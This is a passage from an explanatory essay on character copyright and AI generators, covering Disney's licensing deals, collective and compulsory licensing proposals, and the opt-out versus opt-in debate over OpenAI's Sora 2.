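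Disney has continued to make deals. In August 2026 it agreed to let TikTok users make videos with material from hundreds of its films and shows (CBS News, *Disney deal with TikTok will let people use Marvel, Pixar, Star Wars*, 2026). In November it announced that it would work with Adobe on AI models tailored to its characters and stories (Manfredi, *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling*, 2026). A model built for one owner avoids most of the liability problem, at least while it draws only that owner's characters.

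Licensing works best for companies like Disney, which own many famous characters and can negotiate for all of them at once. An AI company is unlikely to negotiate separately with thousands of illustrators. The White House has suggested that Congress let owners bargain collectively with AI companies without breaking antitrust law. Congress could also create a compulsory license, under which anyone could use a character for a set fee, as it has for some uses of music. But character owners care about where their characters appear. Disney would probably accept less money to keep Elsa out of a vodka advertisement, and a compulsory license would take that choice away unless it excluded such uses.

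A license can also forbid uses that copyright law allows. A studio may prohibit pictures that mock its characters, for example, although fair use would allow many of them. Users would still need a way to make lawful pictures without the studio's approval.

#### Opt-out and opt-in

Under OpenAI's original opt-out policy for Sora 2, copyright owners who had not licensed their characters had to ask the company not to use them. On October 3, 2025, three days after the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised owners controls similar to the opt-in rule that Sora already applied to real people's likenesses.

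An opt-in rule is closer to copyright law, which normally requires permission before copying. An opt-out rule makes every owner keep track of every AI tool and object to each one, which is manageable for Disney but not for most illustrators. Defenders of opt-out can say that many owners don't mind fan pictures, and that a provider can't find and ask every owner.

In practice, opt-in may also help Disney more than illustrators. Once a model has learned a character, the provider can honor the owner's refusal only with a filter that recognizes the character. Providers can do this fairly well for famous characters. They can't do it for a little-known webcomic heroine until her author sends them a picture, so the author would have to contact them first under either opt-in or opt-out.
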